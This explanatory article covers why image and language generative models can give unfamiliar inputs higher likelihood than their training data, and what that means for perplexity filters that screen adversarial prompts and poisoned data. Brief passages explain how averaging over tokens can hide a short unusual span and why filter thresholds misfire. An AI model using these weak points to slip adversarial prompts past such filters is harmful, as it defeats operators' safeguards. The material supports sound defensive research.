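# Why generative models can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs, and what that means for perplexity filters

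## How a model scores an input, and how a filter uses the score

A generative model is a statistical model that learns from examples which inputs are common and which are rare, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. Language models do this for text, and other models do it for images or sound. Many generative models can also score a given input by calculating how probable it is under the model. Engineers use this score to look for *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution*.

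Filtering by likelihood assumes that unfamiliar inputs get low scores. This assumption can fail badly for image models. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles may score pictures of house numbers as more likely than those photographs. Operators now use the same kind of score with language models to block malicious prompts and clean training data.

### Scoring text

The *likelihood* of an input is the probability that a model assigns to it. Statisticians reserve the word for a function of the model's parameters with the data held fixed, but most papers in this literature, including *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021), use it for the score of a single input.

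A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for the whole text $x = x_1 \dots x_N$:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If a model gives the four tokens "The tea is hot" the probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, each given the tokens before it, the likelihood is their product, 1/256. The product for a longer text can be too small for a computer to store, so people usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In base 2, the *log-likelihood* here is −2 − 3 − 1 − 2 = −8 bits (about −5.55 with natural logarithms).

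Longer texts nearly always have lower likelihoods, simply because they contain more factors below 1. To compare texts of different lengths, one divides by the number of tokens. For an input with $D$ values this gives the *bits per dimension*, and raising 2 to that power gives the *perplexity*:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(x)} = p(x)^{-1/N}$$

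In text, a "dimension" is a token, so the example scores 8/4 = 2 bits per token. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally probable options. A lower value on either scale means the text is more predictable to the model. Perplexity doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, as long as the exponential uses the same base.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, scored the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with three simple models. The perplexity was 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for one that used the previous word, and 109 for one that used the previous two words. They add that perplexities are comparable between models only if the vocabularies are identical. A cutoff tuned for one language model is therefore a poor guide for another.

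### Scoring images

For continuous data, such as a length or a voltage, the probability of any exact value is zero, so a model assigns each value a *density*, which is probability per unit of volume. The probability of a region is its *mass*, which is roughly the density there times the region's volume.

Suppose a model spreads all its probability evenly between 0 and 0.1. The total must be 1, so the density on that stretch is 10. A density can be greater than 1 because it is probability per unit of length. Multiplying it by a width gives a probability, so the stretch from 0.02 to 0.03 has a probability of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about neural models, whose density at a point must be integrated over a region to give a probability. The paper still calls the logarithm of the density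 a "log-likelihood", as nearly everyone does.

Digital images fall between the two cases because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, yet many image models assign densities. Such a model can put a narrow spike of density on each whole number and none in between. If the 256 spikes have equal mass and a width of 0.001, the density on each is about 3.9; with a width of one millionth, it is about 3,900. Narrowing the spikes therefore raises the score without limit, even if the model has learned nothing about images.

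The usual remedy is *dequantization*: add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before fitting the density. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show why it works. Let $q$ be the model's density, let $u$ be uniform noise, and let $Q(x)$ be the mass that the model puts on the unit cube of noisy versions of image $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_u \log q(x+u) \;\le\; \log \int q(x+u)\,du \;=\; \log Q(x)$$

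because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The right-hand side is a real log-probability and cannot rise above zero, so spikes no longer pay. The left-hand side is what researchers usually report. Since it is only a lower bound, *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that comparisons put density models at some disadvantage against models that assign probabilities to pixel values directly. The noise matters most for coarse data: *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) reports larger effects where each value has few possible levels, because the noise then takes up more of the range.

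*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets an image's score in bits per dimension as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need per colour value. An uncompressed value takes 8 bits. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. Nalisnick and colleagues report that Glow, a well-known image model, needs 3.46 bits per value on CIFAR-10 images outside its training set, or about 10,600 bits per image. Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to enormous differences in likelihood, since a difference of one bit per dimension over 3,072 values changes the likelihood of the whole image by a factor of $2^{3072}$.

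### Entropy and KL divergence

Some sources are harder to predict than others even for a perfect model. *Entropy* measures this. It is the average negative log-probability of a source's own outputs:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate entropy with a race between eight horses. If all eight are equally likely to attract a bet, the entropy is 3 bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four, it falls to 2 bits, because a message about the bet can use a short code for the favourite. Entropy is higher for varied data than for repetitive data. For continuous variables, an integral over the density replaces the sum over probabilities, and the entropy can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

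*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the extra average cost of scoring data from one distribution $p$ with a model $q$ of another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The second equation splits the average score into entropy, which depends only on the data, and divergence, which depends on the mismatch between the data and the model. Scoring the uneven race with a model that treats all horses as equal gives an average score of 3 bits, with 2 from entropy and 1 from divergence. Scoring the equal race with the uneven model gives an average of 4.25 bits, with 3 from entropy and 1.25 from divergence. The divergence therefore depends on which distribution is the data and which is the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

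Training a generative model usually means minimizing the divergence from the true data distribution $p^*$ to the model. Although $p^*$ is unknown, its entropy is constant, so the task reduces to maximizing the average log-likelihood of the training examples. That average doesn't include other kinds of input, so the only constraint on the probability the model assigns to them is that its total probability mass must be 1.

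That restraint is weak, because a model can have a very good average score and still put most of its probability mass on inputs that look nothing like the data. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that takes 1% of its samples from an excellent image model and 99% from white noise. Its log-likelihood on any image is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, below that of the excellent model. By comparison, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats for images the size of those in CIFAR-10.

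### Four families of model

An *autoregressive model* computes the probability of each element given those before it and multiplies these probabilities, as in the tea example. Language models are autoregressive, and so is PixelCNN, which treats an image as a long sequence of colour values. These models can compute likelihoods exactly.

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible function $f$ that turns data into simple noise, usually with a Gaussian density $p_z$. Its score comes from the change-of-variables formula:

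$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

In a flow such as Glow, the first term scores the noise that $x$ maps to, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. For example, the function $f(x) = 10x$ stretches the interval from 0 to 0.1 onto the interval from 0 to 1. If the noise has density 1 on the longer interval, the data has density 10 on the shorter one, as in the earlier example.

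A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) treats each input $x$ as generated from a hidden code $z$, so that $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. This integral is too hard to compute exactly, so a second network generates codes that could have produced $x$, and the model uses them to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

A *diffusion model* learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data, and generates by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Researchers can also treat it as a density model and measure its likelihoods in bits per dimension. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) points out that training adds Gaussian noise centred on each data point while testing adds uniform noise, and that this mismatch worsens the measured likelihood.

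### Low likelihood as an alarm

The idea of using such a score to flag unfamiliar inputs predates most of these models. Researchers usually trace it to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop was concerned that neural networks used in industry may work well in testing and then receive inputs unlike anything in their training data. The paper describes a way to measure how novel an input is and applies it to a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines.

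Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, set out the rule plainly with a medical case. One fits a density to X-ray images of healthy breast tissue. A high density for a new image indicates that it is normal, and a low density marks it as novel, so that a clinician should look at it. As a formula, with a cutoff $k$:

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } \log p(x) < k$$

The reasoning is sensible. A classifier has probably had few training examples where the density is low, so its answers there are not very reliable.

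A *perplexity filter* blocks or removes text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Taking logarithms shows that it is the same rule:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) > \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(x) < -\log_2 \tau$$

The one change is the division by $N$, which lets a single threshold serve for short and long texts, but averaging can also hide a short unusual passage. Suppose a prompt has 96 ordinary tokens at 2 bits each and four unusual tokens at 10 bits each. The average is 2.32 bits, so the perplexity is about 5, compared with 4 for the ordinary tokens alone and 1,024 for the four unusual ones. Some filters therefore average over a short sliding window. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that there may be no single window size or threshold that suits all topics.

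Such filters mainly target *adversarial prompts*, which are inputs designed to make a language model do what its developers tried to prevent, and *poisoned data*, which is training or reference text planted to change how a model behaves. For prompts, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences, identifies the premise that adversarial prompts occupy a high-perplexity tail that a threshold can separate from ordinary traffic.

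Two numbers describe how well a threshold separates bad inputs from ordinary ones. The *detection rate* is the share of bad inputs that the filter flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. For example, if four ordinary prompts have perplexities of 12, 18, 25 and 60, and four adversarial prompts have perplexities of 20, 90, 300 and 700, a threshold of 50 flags three of the adversarial prompts and one ordinary prompt. Lowering the threshold to 15 flags all four adversarial prompts, but also three of the ordinary ones.

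*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random bad input as stranger than a random ordinary one. The example has 16 pairs of one attack and one ordinary prompt, and the attack has the higher perplexity in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A detector that scores below 0.5 is worse than guessing because it tends to rank bad inputs as more normal than ordinary ones.

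A filter can have a respectable AUROC and still be unusable, because attacks are rare. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that an early perplexity filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts in a test. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a filter with that false positive rate would raise at least a hundred false alarms for every attack it caught.

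Both versions of the rule are also one-sided, since they flag an input only when its likelihood is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier methods in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality* and found none that treated an abnormally high density as a warning sign. A one-sided rule is useful only if unfamiliar inputs get low likelihoods. Ordinary experience with text suggests that they do. A simple model of Shakespeare is nearly useless for predicting the *Wall Street Journal*, so one would expect its perplexity there to be very high, but the same may not be true of every unfamiliar input.

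## The evidence that unfamiliar data can score as more likely

Three research groups reported in 2018 that image models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to the images they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues ran the most thorough tests, and later papers usually start from their results.

### The experiment

The researchers trained Glow on one collection of images and then scored a second collection with the same image size. They trained one model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the small colour pictures in SVHN (Street View House Numbers). They trained another on FashionMNIST, a set of grey thumbnails of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their version of Glow was small enough to fit on one graphics processor and only slightly worse than the original, at 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.35. They expected each model to assign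 lower likelihood to the second collection, because its training data contained nothing similar.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
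| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The house numbers took 1.075 fewer bits per value to encode than the CIFAR-10 test photographs, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image. With this model, an average photograph would take about 10,600 bits and an average house number about 7,300. A difference of 3,300 bits is a likelihood ratio of $2^{3300}$. As its threshold rises, a filter that rejects low-likelihood images would reject the photographs well before the house numbers.

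Overfitting can't explain a gap of this size. The model scored its training photographs only about 240 bits per image better than the test photographs, and it scored the house numbers better than both. Unfamiliarity did worsen the house numbers' scores, since a Glow trained on SVHN itself needed about 1,000 fewer bits per image to encode them than the CIFAR-10 model did. But house numbers take so few bits to encode that they still scored better than the photographs.

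A few extreme images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted the scores of individual images. The whole SVHN and MNIST distributions were shifted towards higher likelihoods. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, scored CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 different categories) modestly higher than ImageNet test images, and SVHN much higher. Real NVP, an older flow, behaved like Glow.

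### The effect runs one way

When Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the training and test datasets, the unfamiliar data no longer scored as more likely. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. An engineer who tested a likelihood filter only on the SVHN model would therefore conclude that it worked well.

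They also tried artificial images. A uniform grey square scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, or about 1,800 bits for the whole image, the highest likelihood of anything they tested on that model. A black square scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST model. Earlier researchers had noticed that generative models often assign their highest likelihoods to constant inputs, so these results were less surprising than the one for house numbers.

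Random pixels received very low likelihoods, at 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 8.686 under the FashionMNIST model. Both figures are worse than the 8 bits that an uncompressed value takes. A rule that rejects low-likelihood inputs would therefore catch random noise but let a blank image through. Nalisnick and colleagues linked SVHN's higher likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values.

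### Controls

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the two main comparisons with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder to check whether the effect was peculiar to Glow. Both models gave higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images, although they compute their scores in very different ways.

They then examined the two terms of Glow's score. The term for the noise that an image maps to was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as one would hope. The stretching term was higher for SVHN by a much larger margin, so SVHN's total was higher. Stretching therefore seemed the likely cause, particularly because training directly rewards a flow for stretching space around the data.

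To test this, they built a version of Glow that stretches space by the same amount for every input, so the stretching term could not favour either collection. Its main layers could shift values but not rescale them. They kept the layers that mix colour channels, whose effect on volume doesn't depend on the image. SVHN still scored higher, so the effect doesn't require variable stretching, even though variable stretching accounted for the gap in the ordinary Glow.

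Nalisnick and colleagues also checked whether the result came from one unlucky training run. They trained five Glow models from different starting values and averaged their likelihoods, but the result was almost identical. They then looked at the scores during training, in case the problem appeared only when the model trained for too long. SVHN scored higher the whole time, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

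### Other groups, other models

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported the same inversion in Glow at about the same time. The model had an AUROC of 0.075 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST did less badly on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.423.

They also trained five models, but combined them differently. In place of a plain average of the likelihoods, they took the average log-likelihood and subtracted its variance across the models:

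$$\text{score}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one model in the group. This method raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 to 1, and on MNIST from 0.423 to 0.766. Glow generally assigned high likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers, but the exact values varied widely between training runs. Averaging alone discards that variation, which may be why it did not help Nalisnick and colleagues.

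*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports the effect in PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers was 0.158, where chance is 0.5. A threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers would also have flagged 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

The same model did much better on most of the other comparisons than on SVHN. It detected Gaussian noise perfectly and scored 0.932 on images of random blobs, about 0.75 on two collections of scene photographs, and 0.694 on textures. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, it scored 0.524, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The only other result below 0.5 was 0.442, for noise in which each value takes one of two levels at random. Such noise looks chaotic but carries only one bit per value, far less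 than a photograph does under any of these models. The average over all eight collections was 0.658, which is mediocre but still above chance.

Better models did not close the gap. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 that needed 3.12 bits per dimension on the test images, compared with 3.46 for the 2018 Glow model. The figure for house numbers also fell, to 2.13, so they still scored about one bit better than CIFAR-10. Celebrity faces scored worse than CIFAR-10, at 3.33, as the old rule predicts. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST scored 2.78 on its own test images, 2.48 on handwritten Japanese characters and 1.50 on MNIST.

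Some density models do not have this problem. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) fitted a single full-covariance Gaussian to CIFAR-10, without a neural network. Its average log-likelihood was about 5,060 on CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,000 on SVHN, and it separated the two datasets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. So did the masked autoregressive flows they trained, which use fully connected networks where Glow uses convolutions.

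The results on FashionMNIST were less encouraging. The Gaussian reached an AUROC of 0.865 against MNIST and a small masked autoregressive flow reached 0.918, but a much larger one reached only 0.735. A still more flexible type of flow gave the two datasets nearly equal likelihoods and an AUROC of 0.5, although it fitted the clothing images better than the Gaussian or the small flow. Fitting the training distribution more closely therefore does not guarantee better detection, and may make it worse. Just and Ghosal tried only one unfamiliar dataset per training set, so their results don't establish that any of these models is reliable in general, but they make it hard to argue that every likelihood model must fail on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

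### The 2024 replication

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, ran a much broader replication. They trained flows and diffusion models on nine collections, four greyscale and five colour, and compared each collection with every other one in its group, which gave 32 comparisons for each type of model. The table shows the AUROC from likelihood alone for some of these comparisons. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

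| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.087 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |

The AUROC fell below 0.5 in 13 of the 32 comparisons for flows and 11 of the 32 for diffusion models, though in several cases only slightly. No pair of collections had an AUROC below 0.5 in both directions.

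The last row of the table suggests that the effect depends on the model as well as the data. The flow scored Omniglot characters as far more likely than clothing, while the diffusion model nearly always scored them as less likely. The diffusion models worked on slightly enlarged images, which may have contributed. Results for faces also vary. The models here tended to score them above CIFAR-10, but the 2021 PixelCNN and the Glow trained by Choi and colleagues did not. Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified and cropped version of CelebA, so the difference could come from the images as well as the models.

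How images are resized can greatly change a detector's results. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites a test of another detector on CIFAR-10 and CelebA in which the AUROC was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502, about chance, when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging had blurred the images, and the detector was picking up the blur.

Kamkari and colleagues also checked whether numerical errors could have produced their results. Some flows stop being invertible in practice on unfamiliar inputs, which would make their scores meaningless, but the flow in this study could reconstruct SVHN images after mapping them to noise. For a diffusion model, computing a likelihood means solving a differential equation in small steps and estimating one of its terms from random samples. Using more steps and more samples made the estimates more accurate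 but did not change how the collections ranked by likelihood. When the task was to tell FashionMNIST from MNIST, using more steps made detection slightly worse.

### What later work has confirmed

Researchers have continued to find this effect since 2018, including in newer models. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and CelebA and again found that SVHN scored higher in both cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the newer Diffusion Transformer can also fail catastrophically at detecting unfamiliar images. Bomatter and colleagues, who work with continuous flows, describe the CIFAR-10 result as widely replicated and consider the likelihoods of modern flows unreliable for this purpose. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*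 (August 2026) still names the "likelihood paradox" as the main limit on likelihood-based detection.

However, most of this evidence comes from the same few datasets of very small images. Repeating the comparison between CIFAR-10 and SVHN makes that result more certain, but adds little evidence about how often the problem occurs elsewhere. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) suggests that it is rare in tabular data.

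### High scores for images that never appear

A model trained on CIFAR-10 generates pictures that look roughly like animals and vehicles, yet it scores pictures of house numbers as more likely. Kamkari and colleagues point out that this is puzzling for two reasons. Training raises the likelihood of familiar images only, and the model never generates house numbers despite scoring them so highly.

They found a sharper conflict when they scored the models' own output. Using likelihood to distinguish the CIFAR-10 flow's samples from SVHN images gave an AUROC of 0.014. For the diffusion model it was 0.000, so almost every SVHN image scored higher than almost every image the model had generated. A poor fit to CIFAR-10 can't fully explain this, because a model's samples follow its own distribution by construction.

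The problem also appeared where likelihood had seemed to work. The flow trained on MNIST separated real digits from clothing perfectly, but the AUROC dropped from 1.000 to 0.007 when its own generated digits replaced the real ones. Results for other models were less extreme. For example, a flow trained on SVHN still scored its own samples above CIFAR-10 images most of the time (AUROC 0.970). The results for diffusion models trained on grey images are hard to interpret because the paper gives an AUROC of 0.000 for generated MNIST digits against clothing in one table and 0.843 in another, which used only 512 images.

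Kamkari and colleagues argue that the highly scored images lie in regions with too little probability mass for the model ever to sample them. Whatever the reason, a high likelihood doesn't mean that a model will often generate an image. If it did, the 2018 model Glow would have generated grey squares more often than animals or vehicles.

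## The typical-set view: the likeliest inputs are not the usual ones

The most likely single outcome of a random process can be one that nobody ever sees. Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times, and the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads on each flip. Each head adds 0.737 bits to a string's negative log-probability and each tail adds 1.322, so the total is 73.7 bits for 100 heads and 97.1 bits for any one string with 60 heads and 40 tails. The all-heads string is therefore about 11 million times more likely than any one of those 60/40 strings. Its probability is still only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so someone who had repeated the 100 flips every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have seen it.

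The usual strings are likely as a group because there are so many of them. About 1.4 × 10²⁸ strings have exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of 8%. Strings with between 50 and 70 heads have a combined probability of about 97%, and each has a negative log-likelihood between 91.2 and 102.9 bits. A filter that rejected only low-likelihood strings would pass 100 heads in a row, even though that result should make us suspect a different coin.

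On the typical-set view, a picture of a house number is roughly like an all-heads sequence from the coin. A CIFAR-10 model gives each such picture a high likelihood, but these pictures fill so little of the space of possible images that the model practically never generates one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed this explanation for the 2018 results in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* and built a detector based on it.

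### The Gaussian shell

Densities behave in the same way. A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has the log-density

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

which is highest at the centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of $d$ squared values that average 1, so it is usually close to $d$. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, and nearly all of them fall between 53 and 58. The log-density at the centre is $d/2$ = 1,536 nats higher than at that distance, yet samples never come near it.

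The likeliest inputs are rarely sampled because they occupy so little volume. The mass in a thin shell of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2}$. Halving the radius from 55.4 multiplies the density by about $e^{1152}$ but divides the shell's volume by about $e^{2129}$. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, which has the highest density but looks nothing like any of the samples. They saw a parallel in their own FashionMNIST model, which gave its highest score to a black square but never generated one.

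For a flow such as Glow, the shell is only an analogy. The house numbers scored high because of Glow's stretching term, and their noise vectors were not unusually close to the centre of the Gaussian. The typical-set view therefore has to apply to the model's full density over images.

Some of the best recent evidence for the typical-set view comes from diffusion models. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduces a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards regions of high density. On CIFAR-10, the sampler's images had higher likelihoods than all 512 ordinary samples drawn from the same noisy starting point. With larger images, the steered samples were blurry or looked like cartoons, depending on when the steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring real photographs of faces also raised their likelihood every time, and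 stronger blur raised it more. Ordinary sampling never produced images with such high likelihoods.

### A definition and a test

The *typical set* makes "usual" precise. Let $H[p]$ be the entropy of a distribution $p$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small tolerance. A sequence of $N$ independent draws belongs to the typical set if its average negative log-likelihood is within $\varepsilon$ of the entropy:

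$$\left|\, -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H[p] \,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The coin has an entropy of 0.971 bits per flip. With a tolerance of 0.06 bits, the typical set for 100 flips consists of the strings with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads string averages 0.737 bits per flip, so it is well outside the set. By a standard theorem of information theory, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the typical set has probability above $1-\varepsilon$ once $N$ is large enough. For one draw from the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes $\frac{1}{2}\left|d - \|x\|^2\right| \le \varepsilon$, which describes the shell.

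Nobody can write down the typical set of a neural network, but checking whether a batch of inputs satisfies the inequality is easy. The procedure of Nalisnick and colleagues has four steps:

1. Estimate the entropy as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. Call it $\hat H$.
2. Take images that the model did not train on, and draw from them, with replacement, 50 batches of $M$ images each. Statisticians call this resampling a *bootstrap*.
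3. For each batch, measure how far its average negative log-likelihood is from $\hat H$, in either direction. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Compute the same distance for a new batch of $M$ images, and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold:

$$\left|\, -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(\tilde x_m) - \hat H \,\right| > \varepsilon_{0.99}$$

With the 2018 CIFAR-10 Glow, the test photographs scored 0.078 bits per dimension away from the training average, and the house numbers scored 0.997 away. The grey square was 2.8 away, and random pixels were 12.4 away in the opposite direction.

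The first step estimates the entropy from training images, although the theory concerns the model's typical set and the model's own samples would be the more natural source. Nalisnick and colleagues tried using samples, and the test usually performed worse. With the FashionMNIST Glow, it flagged every batch from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces, when the entropy came from training images, but none when it came from samples, even with 25 images per batch. They attribute the difference mostly to the wider spread of likelihoods among samples. In practice, then, the test compares a batch with the training data and is only loosely connected to what the model would generate.

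### Results for batches

The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test raised false alarms on at most 5% of familiar batches.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
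| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

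With ten images per batch, the test solves the case that made the problem famous, though much of its success comes from averaging. An ordinary t-test for a difference in mean log-likelihood did about as well nearly everywhere. It flagged 44% of pairs of house-number images, compared with 42% for the typicality test. A check on whether the noise behind an image lies near the Gaussian shell, adapted from the method of Choi and colleagues, did much worse on house numbers, flagging only 35% of batches of 25. That fits the earlier finding that house numbers get their high scores from stretching. Nalisnick and colleagues also could not reproduce the perfect separation of house numbers from photographs that Choi and colleagues reported for their group of five models.

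The test fails when unfamiliar inputs get the same likelihoods as familiar ones. The PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing, so larger batches did not help. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to that of the training faces than the average for new faces was, so any threshold that caught the CIFAR images would also have flagged the new faces. Faces and CIFAR images overlapped much less under the PixelCNN and the VAE, so whether a collection looks typical depends on the model as well as the images.

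### One input at a time

Results for batches overstate how well the method would work as a prompt filter, because such a filter usually has to judge one text at a time. The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so scores for 25-image batches have one-fifth the spread of scores for single images. Even with batches of two, the test using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 missed more than half of the house-number images.

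The theorem is also less useful here because it needs a large $N$, and a single image has $N = 1$. A single draw from the Gaussian avoids this problem because its log-density is a sum over 3,072 independent coordinates, so it behaves like a long sequence. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so the same reasoning does not carry over. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) write that they know of proofs that samples concentrate in a typical set only for special classes of distribution, which exclude many found in practice.

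Real images may not lie in a thin shell. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a model to give log-densities directly and scored 50,000 test images from a 64 × 64 greyscale version of ImageNet. The highest density was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest. For the same number of samples from a Gaussian of the same dimension, the ratio would be less than 10²⁰⁰. Small objects on blank backgrounds scored highest and dense textures lowest. Two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly the same scores, so the spread is unlikely to come from the choice of training images, although both models could share a bias.

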